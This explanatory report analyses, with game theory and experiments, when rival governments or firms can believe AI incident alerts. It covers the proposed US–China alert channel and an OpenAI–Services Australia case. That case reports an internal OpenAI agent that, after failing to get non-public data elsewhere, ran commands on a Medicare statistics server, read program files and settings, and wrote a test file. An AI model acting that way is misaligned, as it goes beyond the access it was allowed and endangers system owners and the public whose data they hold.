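# Credibility and Strategic Misuse of AI Incident Alerts Between Rivals

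## What an AI incident alert says and what the recipient cannot check

An AI incident alert is a message in which one party, the sender, tells another, the recipient, that an AI system has done harm or may be about to. The recipient must then decide how to respond. In this report, the two are rival governments or companies that compete to build the most capable systems and might each gain if the other slowed down. Some alerts include evidence. An alert is what game theorists call cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and it contains nothing the recipient can check.

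Rivals have a practical reason to want such messages, since a model that gets out of a laboratory in one country can reach computers in another, and two developers who train similar models in similar ways may run into the same fault. But the evidence usually sits on the sender's machines, in records the sender treats as secret, and the recipient's reaction affects the competition between them. The recipient may suffer the harm if it ignores a true alert, or halt valuable work for nothing if it acts on a false one.

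### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incident alerts, after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks did not cover export controls on AI chips, and Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the AI discussions as part of consultations on trade and the economy.

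Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The two governments then published their accounts, each with a single sentence on the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese account uses "AI" instead of "SI" and places the next exchange "in November", as does *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a dispatch from the state news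 agency, Xinhua. An Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

At a gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the public material did not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. The governments had not announced a date for the talks by 17 November, and as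 of early December 2026 it remains unclear whether the talks took place or settled any of these points.

The gaps affect what the two governments believe as well as how they administer alerts. If they have not agreed on a reporting threshold, a month without alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the other side considered an incident too small to report. If they have not agreed on duties, a recipient that stays silent after an alert may be checking it, dismissing it or failing to read it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to an EconoTimes summary, that without shared criteria for notice and response one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even those.

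A more developed design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- establishing procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
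- consulting and reviewing after an incident.

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries hold regular talks about safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

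Two of the four functions directly affect whether a recipient can believe an alert. Shared definitions would clarify what the sender is claiming. If both sides took part candidly, review after the event would give each a record of how often the other's alerts had been right, which neither has today.

### Five claims in one message

An alert can look like a single statement, but it usually contains several, and a recipient may have good reason to accept some and doubt others. Suppose a developer warns a rival that one of its models has copied itself onto outside computers. The warning breaks down into five claims:

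1. An event occurred: copies of the model are on machines outside the laboratory.
2. This caused it: the model made the copies itself, without help from an employee or an intruder.
3. It is this severe: the copies work, and they can do damage.
4. It is continuing: some copies are still running.
5. The recipient should do this: suspend training of models with a similar design.

The first four are about facts, though not everyone can see the same ones. The fifth is advice. It depends on the other four and on what the recipient would lose by responding, so two parties who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do. The sender's bias is the gap between the response it wants and the response that is best for the recipient. The bias is large if, for example, a developer wants its competitor to pause for six months when a week of checks would serve the competitor better.

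### What Australia could check for itself

A recent case shows that some of the five claims are easier to check than others. In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, told the agency Services Australia that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agency runs this service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health programmes.

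Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the event, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check, started validating it on Monday 14 September and confirmed a vulnerability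 on the 15th.

According to the email, the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting interface, without a private account or password. It had then read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or established ongoing access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Its main public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), came later and was dated 28 September. In it, the company apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

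Services Australia could test part of the first claim without OpenAI's help, because the email described a flaw in the agency's own server. On 15 September, its staff confirmed only that the flaw existed. This made the reported intrusion much more believable, since someone inventing the story would have needed to know of a real flaw, but it did not show that anyone had used the flaw in June. To show that, the agency would need server logs from the time that were detailed enough to reconstruct the requests.

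The cause was much harder to check from Canberra. Logs might show which requests arrived and from which addresses, but not whether a model had chosen those requests or an engineer had steered it, or what instructions the model was working under. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI holds the records that could support or undermine that account. Even if the agency took up the offer of supporting evidence, it could not be sure the company had handed over all of it.

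The agency could only partly check severity, by looking for signs that anyone had read patient records. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of this, but the value of that assurance depends partly on how well OpenAI had looked. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was similarly cautious on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

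Public accounts also differed on whether the model had written anything to the server. Prime Minister Albanese said it had, but Novaknown, a small news site, pointed out that OpenAI's published account at the time mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The private email to Services Australia does mention the small test file, which may largely explain the apparent conflict. People who judge an alert from its public version may be judging a different message from the one the recipient got.

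The agency could address any continuing danger to its own system by closing the security hole, and its staff were already strengthening the system's defences on 14 September. But only OpenAI was in a position to find out whether its models were still doing similar things elsewhere, and in late September it said its wider review was ongoing.

The agency could easily follow the implied advice to fix the flaw without first establishing the cause or the severity, because repairing one's own server is worthwhile even if the story about the model is wrong.

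A rival's alert will seldom be so easy to check or come from a sender with so little to gain. In this case the intrusion reached the recipient's own machines, and OpenAI had no evident competitive interest in what Services Australia did next. In the US–China channel Bessent describes, by contrast, each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. If the same kind of failure had stayed inside a laboratory, the recipient would have had no server to test and would have had to rely on the sender's records for the first four claims. Acting on the fifth might have been expensive.

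Two governments could narrow the problem by leaving the cause out of their first messages. An alert limited to what happened and whether it is continuing would be quicker to send and would contain no accusation or confession. But the recipient could hardly judge whether its own models are likely to fail in the same way without knowing why the sender's did.

### True, mistaken, deceptive and missing alerts

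Alerts differ in whether the hazard is real and whether the sender believes it is. In a true alert, the hazard exists and the sender believes it does. In an honest false alarm, the sender believes in a hazard that doesn't exist, perhaps because an engineer misread a log or mistook a harmless test for an escape. A deceptive alert is one the sender knows is false, exaggerated or misleading. Misleading alerts include those in which every sentence is accurate but the overall impression is wrong.

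These labels fit individual claims better than whole messages. A sender can report a real event but knowingly exaggerate its severity, or describe the event correctly but make an honest mistake about its cause. A recipient who discovers the error often cannot tell whether it was deliberate. An honest false alarm and a deceptive alert can contain the same words and fail the same check, because they differ in what the sender knew.

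The recipient also cannot check why it has heard nothing. In the Australian case, the silence had several causes in turn. At first OpenAI sent nothing because its security team had not yet identified the episode. By 12 August the team knew about it but had still not told Services Australia. The warning then went unread for about a day and a half. The agency could not have told these periods apart, or distinguished any of them from a period when nothing had happened.

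### How far an alert should move the recipient

A recipient rarely starts from total ignorance. It has some view of how likely the hazard is before any message arrives, and this probability is its prior. The probability it holds after the alert is its posterior. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two:

P(hazard | alert) = P(alert | hazard) × P(hazard) ÷ P(alert)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the posterior, P(hazard) is the prior, and P(alert) is the chance of receiving an alert whether or not the hazard is real.

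Suppose 1,000 situations look the same to the recipient, and 100 of them involve a real hazard, so the prior is 10%. The sender detects and reports 80 of the 100 hazards. It also sends alerts in 90 of the 900 situations without a hazard.

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hazard | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The recipient gets 170 alerts, of which 80 are true, so the probability of an incident after an alert is 80 ÷ 170, or about 47%. An alert raises the probability almost fivefold, but it is still slightly more likely to be false than true. If no alert arrives, the probability falls to 20 ÷ 830, or about 2.4%.

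Now suppose that 45 of the 90 false alerts are honest mistakes and 45 are deceptive. If the recipient could rule out deception, it would face 80 true alerts and 45 false ones, and its posterior would rise to 64%. If instead the sender issued alerts in 720 of the 900 harmless situations, the recipient would get 800 alerts, 80 of them true, and its posterior would be 10%, the same as its prior. Because this sender would report danger 80% of the time whether or not there was any, its alerts would carry no information, however alarming their wording.

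The recipient's prior estimate of the hazard matters just as much. A recipient that thought the hazard had a 1% probability before the alert, and trusted the sender as much as in the table, would raise its estimate to about 7.5%. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same alert and reach very different estimates.

The weak point in any such calculation is the false-alert rate. Nobody can measure a rival's rate the way an engineer measures a smoke detector's, because some false alerts depend on what the rival would gain if the recipient believed them, and that can change from month to month.

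## When a rival's unsupported word carries information

One way to estimate a rival's false-alert rate is to write down what the rival gains from being believed and work out what a self-interested sender would do. Economists have analysed such situations as cheap-talk games since Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model in 1982. The version below is about the simplest that fits an AI incident alert. The sender can only raise the alarm or stay silent, so the model leaves out degrees of exaggeration.

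### A game with two messages and two responses

The game has three steps.

1. The sender learns whether a hazard is real. The probability that it is real is 0.1, and both sides know this figure.
2. The sender issues an alert or stays silent. Neither costs anything.
3. The recipient, who cannot inspect the sender's systems, pauses its own work or carries on.

The recipient loses 20 if it pauses, but the pause fully protects it. If it continues and the hazard is real, it loses 100. The sender gains 10 from any pause, because its competitor falls behind, and loses 30 if the recipient ignores a real hazard, because some of the harm reaches the sender too. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. For now, the sender detects every hazard and never raises a false alarm by mistake.

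| | Recipient pauses | Recipient carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard is real | Sender +10, recipient −20 | Sender −30, recipient −100 |
| No hazard | Sender +10, recipient −20 | Sender 0, recipient 0 |

The recipient loses 20 if it pauses, and an average of 100 times the probability of a hazard if it carries on. It should therefore pause only if its posterior probability of a hazard is at least 0.2. With no message, it would carry on, because the expected loss of 10 is smaller than the certain loss of 20.

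Suppose the recipient trusts alerts, pausing after each one and carrying on after silence. If the hazard is real, the sender gets 10 by sending an alert and −30 by staying silent. If there is no hazard, it gets 10 by sending an alert and 0 by staying silent. The sender therefore always sends an alert. In 1,000 situations the recipient would get 1,000 alerts, 100 of them true, and its posterior probability of a hazard would be 0.1, the same as its prior. It would lose 20 by pausing each time to avoid an average loss of 10, so it stops pausing and ignores the 100 true alerts along with the 900 false ones.

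Pausing after only some alerts does not solve the problem. If the recipient paused after 30% of alerts and never after silence, a false alert would still earn the sender 3 on average. As long as an alert makes a pause even slightly more likely than silence does, this sender will always send one.

Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and in a babbling one the recipient acts the same way whatever it hears. The sender may still reveal a little information, for instance by staying silent in some harmless cases. But it can never reveal enough to raise the posterior to 0.2 and change the recipient's decision, because a sender whose alerts could do that would start sending more of them.

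Both sides lose by this. The recipient loses 10 per situation on average, but would lose only 2 if the sender always told the truth. The sender loses 3 on average, but would gain 1 if it were truthful and believed. The sender would therefore benefit from being bound to honesty, but it can't bind itself with a promise, because a liar would make the same promise.

In this game, the sender's alerts are not credible because it gains 10 from a needless pause, even though it would also suffer if the hazard were real. Raising its loss from a real hazard from 30 to 300 would make it more eager to warn of real hazards, but it would send exactly the same false alerts, because that loss never arises when there is no hazard.

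Further conversation does not help either if the receiver cannot check the answers and the sender faces no penalty for lying. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a related game in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. In that game, messages carry no information in any stationary equilibrium (roughly, one in which the players' rules of behaviour stay the same over time), even with any finite number of extra rounds of talk. A hotline that allows follow-up questions has the same weakness unless some answers can be checked or some lies are penalised.

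### How many honest senders it takes

The recipient may not be sure that its rival is so calculating. Suppose a share h of senders are honest and issue an alert if and only if the hazard is real. The remaining 1 − h are strategic and always issue one. The recipient cannot tell the two types apart.

If the hazard is real, an alert is certain. If it is not, an alert arrives only when the sender is strategic, which has probability 1 − h. Writing p for the prior, Bayes' rule gives:

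P(hazard | alert) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − h))

With p = 0.1, the posterior is at least 0.2 when 0.9 × (1 − h) is at most 0.4, so h must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56.

| Share of honest senders (h) | Alerts in 1,000 situations | Posterior after an alert | Recipient's best response | Recipient's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | Ignore | 10 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 18% | Ignore | 10 |
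| 0.6 | 460 | 22% | Pause | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 53% | Pause | 3.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | Pause | 2 |

All the rows assume that strategic senders keep issuing alerts even when nobody responds. Just above the threshold, the recipient responds to alerts but gains little from doing so. At h = 0.6, it pauses 460 times, 360 of them unnecessarily, and ends up only slightly better off than if it had ignored every alert. At h = 0.5, the recipient ignores true alarms from the honest half of senders because the other half are strategic.

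In practice, a government faces one particular rival rather than a random draw from a pool, so it has to read h as its confidence that this sender, on this occasion, would stay silent if there were no hazard. It might have that confidence because it trusts the people involved, or because it thinks the rival has nothing to gain from a pause this month.

Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, derive the same threshold in general form, for a sender who may or may not be free to go back on an announced reporting plan. If t is the posterior at which the recipient acts, the required share is:

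h = (t − p) ÷ (t × (1 − p))

The confidence a recipient needs in the sender's honesty depends heavily on the hazard's prior probability and the cost of responding. If the prior were 1% instead of 10%, the recipient would need to be 96% confident. Unprecedented incidents, for which a warning channel is most needed, are therefore the hardest to convey by words alone. If a pause cost 50 instead of 20, the required confidence would be 89%, and if it cost 12, only 19%. A sender with a weak reputation is thus more likely to persuade the recipient to take a small precaution than to halt for a long time.

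The required share of honest senders is also higher if they make mistakes. The honest senders in the table never do. If they instead caught 80% of real hazards and raised a false alarm in 10% of harmless situations, like the sender in the earlier example, the required share would rise from 0.56 to about 0.68.

### When free words are enough

A rival's unsupported alert can be credible if one payoff in the game changes so that the sender gains nothing from a needless pause. When there is no hazard, the sender then gets 0 whether or not the recipient pauses, so it has no reason to lie. When the hazard is real, it still wants the recipient to know. The recipient can therefore believe the alert, with a posterior of 1, and pause, even though sending the alert still doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the recipient still can't check it. At exactly 0, the sender is indifferent about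 lying, which gives the recipient only weak grounds for trust. If a needless pause hurt the sender even slightly, for example because the two sides share customers or suppliers, it would strictly prefer to tell the truth.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show when an unsupported claim carries information, using the example of a job applicant, Sally. She knows her own ability, but the employer thinks it is equally likely to be high or low. In their first example, Sally prefers the demanding job if her ability is high and the undemanding one if it is low, so she tells the truth and the employer believes her. In their second example, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. Because she would claim high ability either way, the claim conveys nothing, and the employer gives her the undemanding job even if her ability is high.

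Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. They suggest that people apply a version of this test in everyday life by starting from a statement's literal meaning and asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" OpenAI's email to Services Australia passes fairly easily, since the company had no evident use for a needless repair to a Medicare server, but an alert asking a direct competitor to stop training for six months does not pass so easily.

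Even when nobody has a reason to lie, there is still a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the recipient ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the recipient is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd between people who share a language and have no conflict of interest. They think cheap talk can fail because the recipient doesn't believe the sender, but shouldn't fail because the recipient doesn't understand the message.

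Rivals with a new channel cannot assume they will understand each other's messages. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of cheap-talk research, opens with the philosopher David Lewis's example of an alert that worked. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church put one lantern in the belfry if British troops were setting out by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere rode to warn the countryside accordingly. The sexton and Revere wanted the same thing, so neither doubted the other. But lanterns have no natural meaning, so the signal also depended on a code they had agreed on beforehand. Washington and Beijing would come closer to such a code by defining a reportable incident, but a definition would not reduce the motive to lie.

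A sender might try to show good faith by adding that it is pausing too. For claims about intentions like this one, Farrell and Rabin also ask whether the speaker would want to follow through if the listener believed it. If so, they call the claim self-committing. In one of their examples, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would also say it, since she gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. Farrell and Rabin find the same structure when one firm proposes to a competitor that both cut output, because each would like the other to accept even if it did not intend to comply itself.

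They still suspect that such talk would do a good deal to bring the hunters together, and point out that antitrust law treats free talk between competitors about prices as dangerous. Saying "We are pausing too" may therefore make a joint pause more likely when both sides would prefer one, but it is poor evidence that the hazard exists.

### Why rivals misrepresent what they know

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used the same logic to explain how governments can end up fighting a war that both would rather avoid. War destroys things the two sides could have divided. If each has an even chance of winning a $100 prize and fighting costs each of them $20, war is worth $30 to each, and both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30. They may fail to agree on such a split if each privately believes it is the stronger. This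 leaves open why they don't just tell each other what they know.

Fearon answers that each side also wants a good share of the prize. A government can gain concessions by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. It may also gain by hiding them, if disclosure would expose a weakness, spoil a surprise attack or make it look like the aggressor. In his formal model, one state can announce what it would fight over before a second state decides how much to take from it. If the announcement carries no penalty, the second state takes the same amount whatever it hears, at least in every equilibrium where it does not choose the amount at random. This is because a state that would fight and a state that would give way would both announce whatever led to the smallest loss, much as the strategic sender always picks the message that produces a pause.

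His main historical case includes a true warning that had little effect. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia did go on to fight, but Berlin had discounted the warning because it expected Russia to say it would fight whether or not it meant to.

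The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how strongly Germany was backing Austria. Fearon argues that this kept Bethmann Hollweg from asking Britain directly what it would do, and that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. An AI developer that gets an alert could face a similar difficulty, because the questions it most needs to ask may reveal what it is doing. If it asks about a particular training method, for example, it may reveal that it uses that method.

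Fearon's other case, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, shows why a truthful sender may withhold its evidence. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, and Japan knew far more than Russia did about the quality of its own army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed that its chances were even, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. A developer might likewise have to reveal how its system works to explain an incident in enough detail to convince a competitor.

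Fearon's two wars are illustrations, so they cannot show how often governments discount true warnings. Berlin may have had other reasons for dismissing St Petersburg. Fearon also allows that unsupported statements can matter in some kinds of bargaining, and that repeated dealings and actions that require a sacrifice change the result. His other explanation for war is that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post, applies his argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI and puts more weight on this explanation than on misrepresentation.

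### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

Laboratory experiments let researchers set the conflict of interest exactly and count the lies. For *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003 working paper, published as an article in 2006), Cai and Wang recruited mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender sent the receiver a message about it, which could be false, and the receiver chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed amount, called the bias. Both players knew the bias. Roles changed at random, and no two people were paired twice.

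The researchers measured information by correlation, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two quantities and 0 means no linear relation. The table's predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Observed | Number and receiver's choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
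| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory implies, less information got through as interests diverged. But at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, messages still carried information. When senders reported a 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1. The senders inflated their reports, though many did not inflate them as far as they could. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to behave more strategically, even over 31 rounds.

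The extra candour did not make receivers better off. At a bias of 4, they earned an average of 65.84 points a round, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.59. Receivers believed too much, and senders gained from it, earning 36.89 points against a predicted 29.46.

Later work broadly supports this. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that, across about 25 years of experiments, messages carry less information as interests diverge, but senders still reveal more than equilibrium predicts, often by naively adding some amount to the truth.

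The experiment by Lizzeri and colleagues is closer to the alert game, because the receiver makes a yes-or-no choice and the sender always wants the same answer. They recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University and divided them among six versions of the game. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A receiver should therefore guess red only if a message raises the probability of red from one third to at least one half.

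In the version nearest to cheap talk, the message had a 20% chance of following a plan the sender had announced before seeing the ball. Otherwise it followed a choice the sender made privately after seeing it. Under the threshold formula, the plan had to bind at least half the time for messages to be useful, so the researchers expected these messages to carry no useful information. As predicted, the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideally rational receiver was 0.00. When the chance was 80%, the correlation rose to 0.32, short of the predicted 0.50.

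Senders in the 20% version did convey a little information. An ideal receiver's estimate that the ball was red would have averaged 0.41 when it was red and 0.30 when it was blue, compared with 0.33 in both cases under pure babbling. Those averages are roughly what 27% honest senders would produce in the alert game. A little extra honesty could shift the receiver's choice slightly in the game with numbers, but here it mostly had no effect because the receiver's estimate had to cross a threshold to change the choice.

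### From students to governments

Whether rival governments would show the same excess honesty depends on what causes it. Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast two explanations, a preference for telling the truth and limited strategic thinking. *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, provides evidence for the first. People in the experiment who were willing to pay to punish liars also told the truth more often than predicted. Cai and Wang's data fit the second well. They could classify about three quarters of their subjects by how many steps ahead the subjects reasoned, starting with senders who always told the truth and receivers who always believed them.

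Limited strategic thinking seems unlikely to persist in a government. Several offices would probably review an alert to a rival and have time to consider how the other side will read it, and the stakes would be far higher than the $10 to $32 that Cai and Wang's subjects earned on average in a session. A dislike of lying might be more likely to persist, since engineers and officials have consciences and professional duties, and a deceptive alert could need several of them to cooperate. But an official may feel less guilty about misleading a foreign rival than a student does about misleading a classmate.

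The laboratory setting also lacks some conditions that could make real alerts more believable. Subjects met once and anonymously, so they had no reputation to protect, and they knew the sender's bias exactly. Governments have to guess at a rival's bias, and a government that is unsure whether its rival would gain from a pause has some reason to believe an alert it would otherwise dismiss.

Receivers may differ even more than senders. Students were too trusting and did worse as a result, whereas the German leaders of 1914 had decided how much to believe a Russian warning before it arrived. A government that already regards its rival as hostile will probably behave more like the Germans, and could then ignore the rival's warnings whether or not they are honest.

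The experiments are a reason for a recipient facing the alert game's numbers to set h somewhat above zero. The New York results imply an h of 27%, though part of that came from the binding plans. Even that value would raise the posterior from 10% to only about 13%, and the recipient would still do better to carry on.

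## Exaggerated severity and selected evidence

The sender in the alert game could only raise the alarm or stay silent. A sender that has found a real fault can also exaggerate its severity, or describe it accurately but show only the evidence that makes it look bad. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model shows how much a recipient can learn from a sender that wants to exaggerate. Economists have a separate theory for senders that select from true evidence.

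### How bias limits a severity scale

Suppose severity runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst case), and every value is equally likely. The sender knows the severity and sends a free, uncheckable message about it. The recipient then chooses a response from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a complete halt). The recipient's ideal response equals the severity, while the sender's ideal is higher by a fixed bias, b, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual response and its ideal, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

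A sender with a bias of 0.1 can't credibly report an exact severity. If the recipient took every figure at face value, the sender would report an incident of severity 0.4 as 0.5. If the recipient expected this and subtracted 0.1 from each report, the sender would report 0.6 instead, and each further correction would lead the sender to exaggerate more.

Two broad levels can work. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", and "low" means a severity below some cutoff t. The recipient does best to respond with the middle of the range, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". The cutoff holds only if a sender whose incident lies exactly on it is indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal response, t + b, must then be halfway between the two responses:

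t + b = (t/2 + (1 + t)/2) ÷ 2

t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the recipient responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A sender with an incident of severity 0.2 would like a response of 0.3, so it would exaggerate slightly if it could. But its only way to exaggerate is to report "high", which gets a response 0.35 above what it wants. It truthfully reports "low" instead, because that response is only 0.15 below what it wants.

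A cutoff in the middle of the scale would not last. If "high" meant 0.5 or more, the recipient would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75, and every sender with an incident above 0.4 would say "high". Once the recipient adjusted, senders would start saying "high" at 0.35, then at 0.325, and the cutoff would settle at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, the cutoff would fall to 0, so every sender would say "high" and the message would carry no information.

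A smaller bias allows more levels. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each level must be longer than the one below it by 4b, where b is the bias. A bias of 0.1 therefore rules out three levels. The middle level would have to be 0.4 longer than the lowest and the top level 0.8 longer than the lowest, and those extra lengths alone add up to more than the whole scale.

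| Bias | Most levels possible | Cutoffs | Recipient's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Two crude levels remove 63% of the loss the recipient would suffer with no information when the bias is 0.1, but only 27% when it is 0.2. These figures describe the best case, because equilibria with fewer levels, including babbling, always exist too. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which uses a related model, states that equilibria with more levels are more informative only when lying carries no penalty.

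The sender's bias also hurts the sender. Its average loss equals the recipient's plus b², so at a bias of b = 0.1 it loses 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the recipient always knew the truth. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) compares this sender with one that can publicly commit to a reporting rule before it learns anything. In this game, the second sender chooses to reveal everything.

### Why a coarse scale can be more credible

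Suppose the sender in an incident channel has a bias of 0.1. A severity scale with only "minor" and "serious" would lose detail, but the recipient could believe it, provided the bar for "serious" was low enough. Negotiators might prefer a more detailed scale because it seems to carry more information. But if they chose five levels of equal width and the recipient took them at face value, the sender would report half of the incidents in each of the lower four levels as one level worse. The recipient would learn to discount the reports, and the sender would inflate them further.

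The levels are also narrowest at the bottom of the scale. With a bias of 0.04, the sender can distinguish three grades of incident in the lower half but almost none in the upper half. Calling an incident minor goes against the sender's interest, so the recipient can trust fine distinctions between minor incidents. But it has to treat "serious" as a broad category, however the sender describes the incident.

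Negotiators could also define reportable events by type instead of grading their severity, so that governments would have no grade to inflate. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. An AI equivalent might be the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The same paper criticises California's AI law, SB 53, for treating such a theft as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. If an alert channel used that rule, governments would often not send an alert until the harm had happened.

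A coarse scale works only if the sender's bias is moderate. It restrains a sender that wants a slightly stronger response than the recipient does, because reporting the next level up would produce a much stronger response than even the sender wants. The sender in the alert game wanted a pause whether or not there was a hazard, so no scale would restrain it. Real governments also don't know each other's bias precisely, so they could easily set the threshold for "serious" in the wrong place and end up with nearly every incident reported at that level.

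Bias can also depend on who is listening. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to conversations with witnesses. In one of its cases, a witness increases the effective bias and so reduces the number of usable levels. So if a government also wants to impress voters or allies, its private alerts may be more informative than its public ones.

A recipient need not distrust every part of an alert equally. *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a result in which a sender with several kinds of information may fully reveal some and be vague about others. For example, a rival with a strong reason to overstate the danger might have no reason to misstate which type of model failed.

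### AI models that exaggerate by a fixed amount

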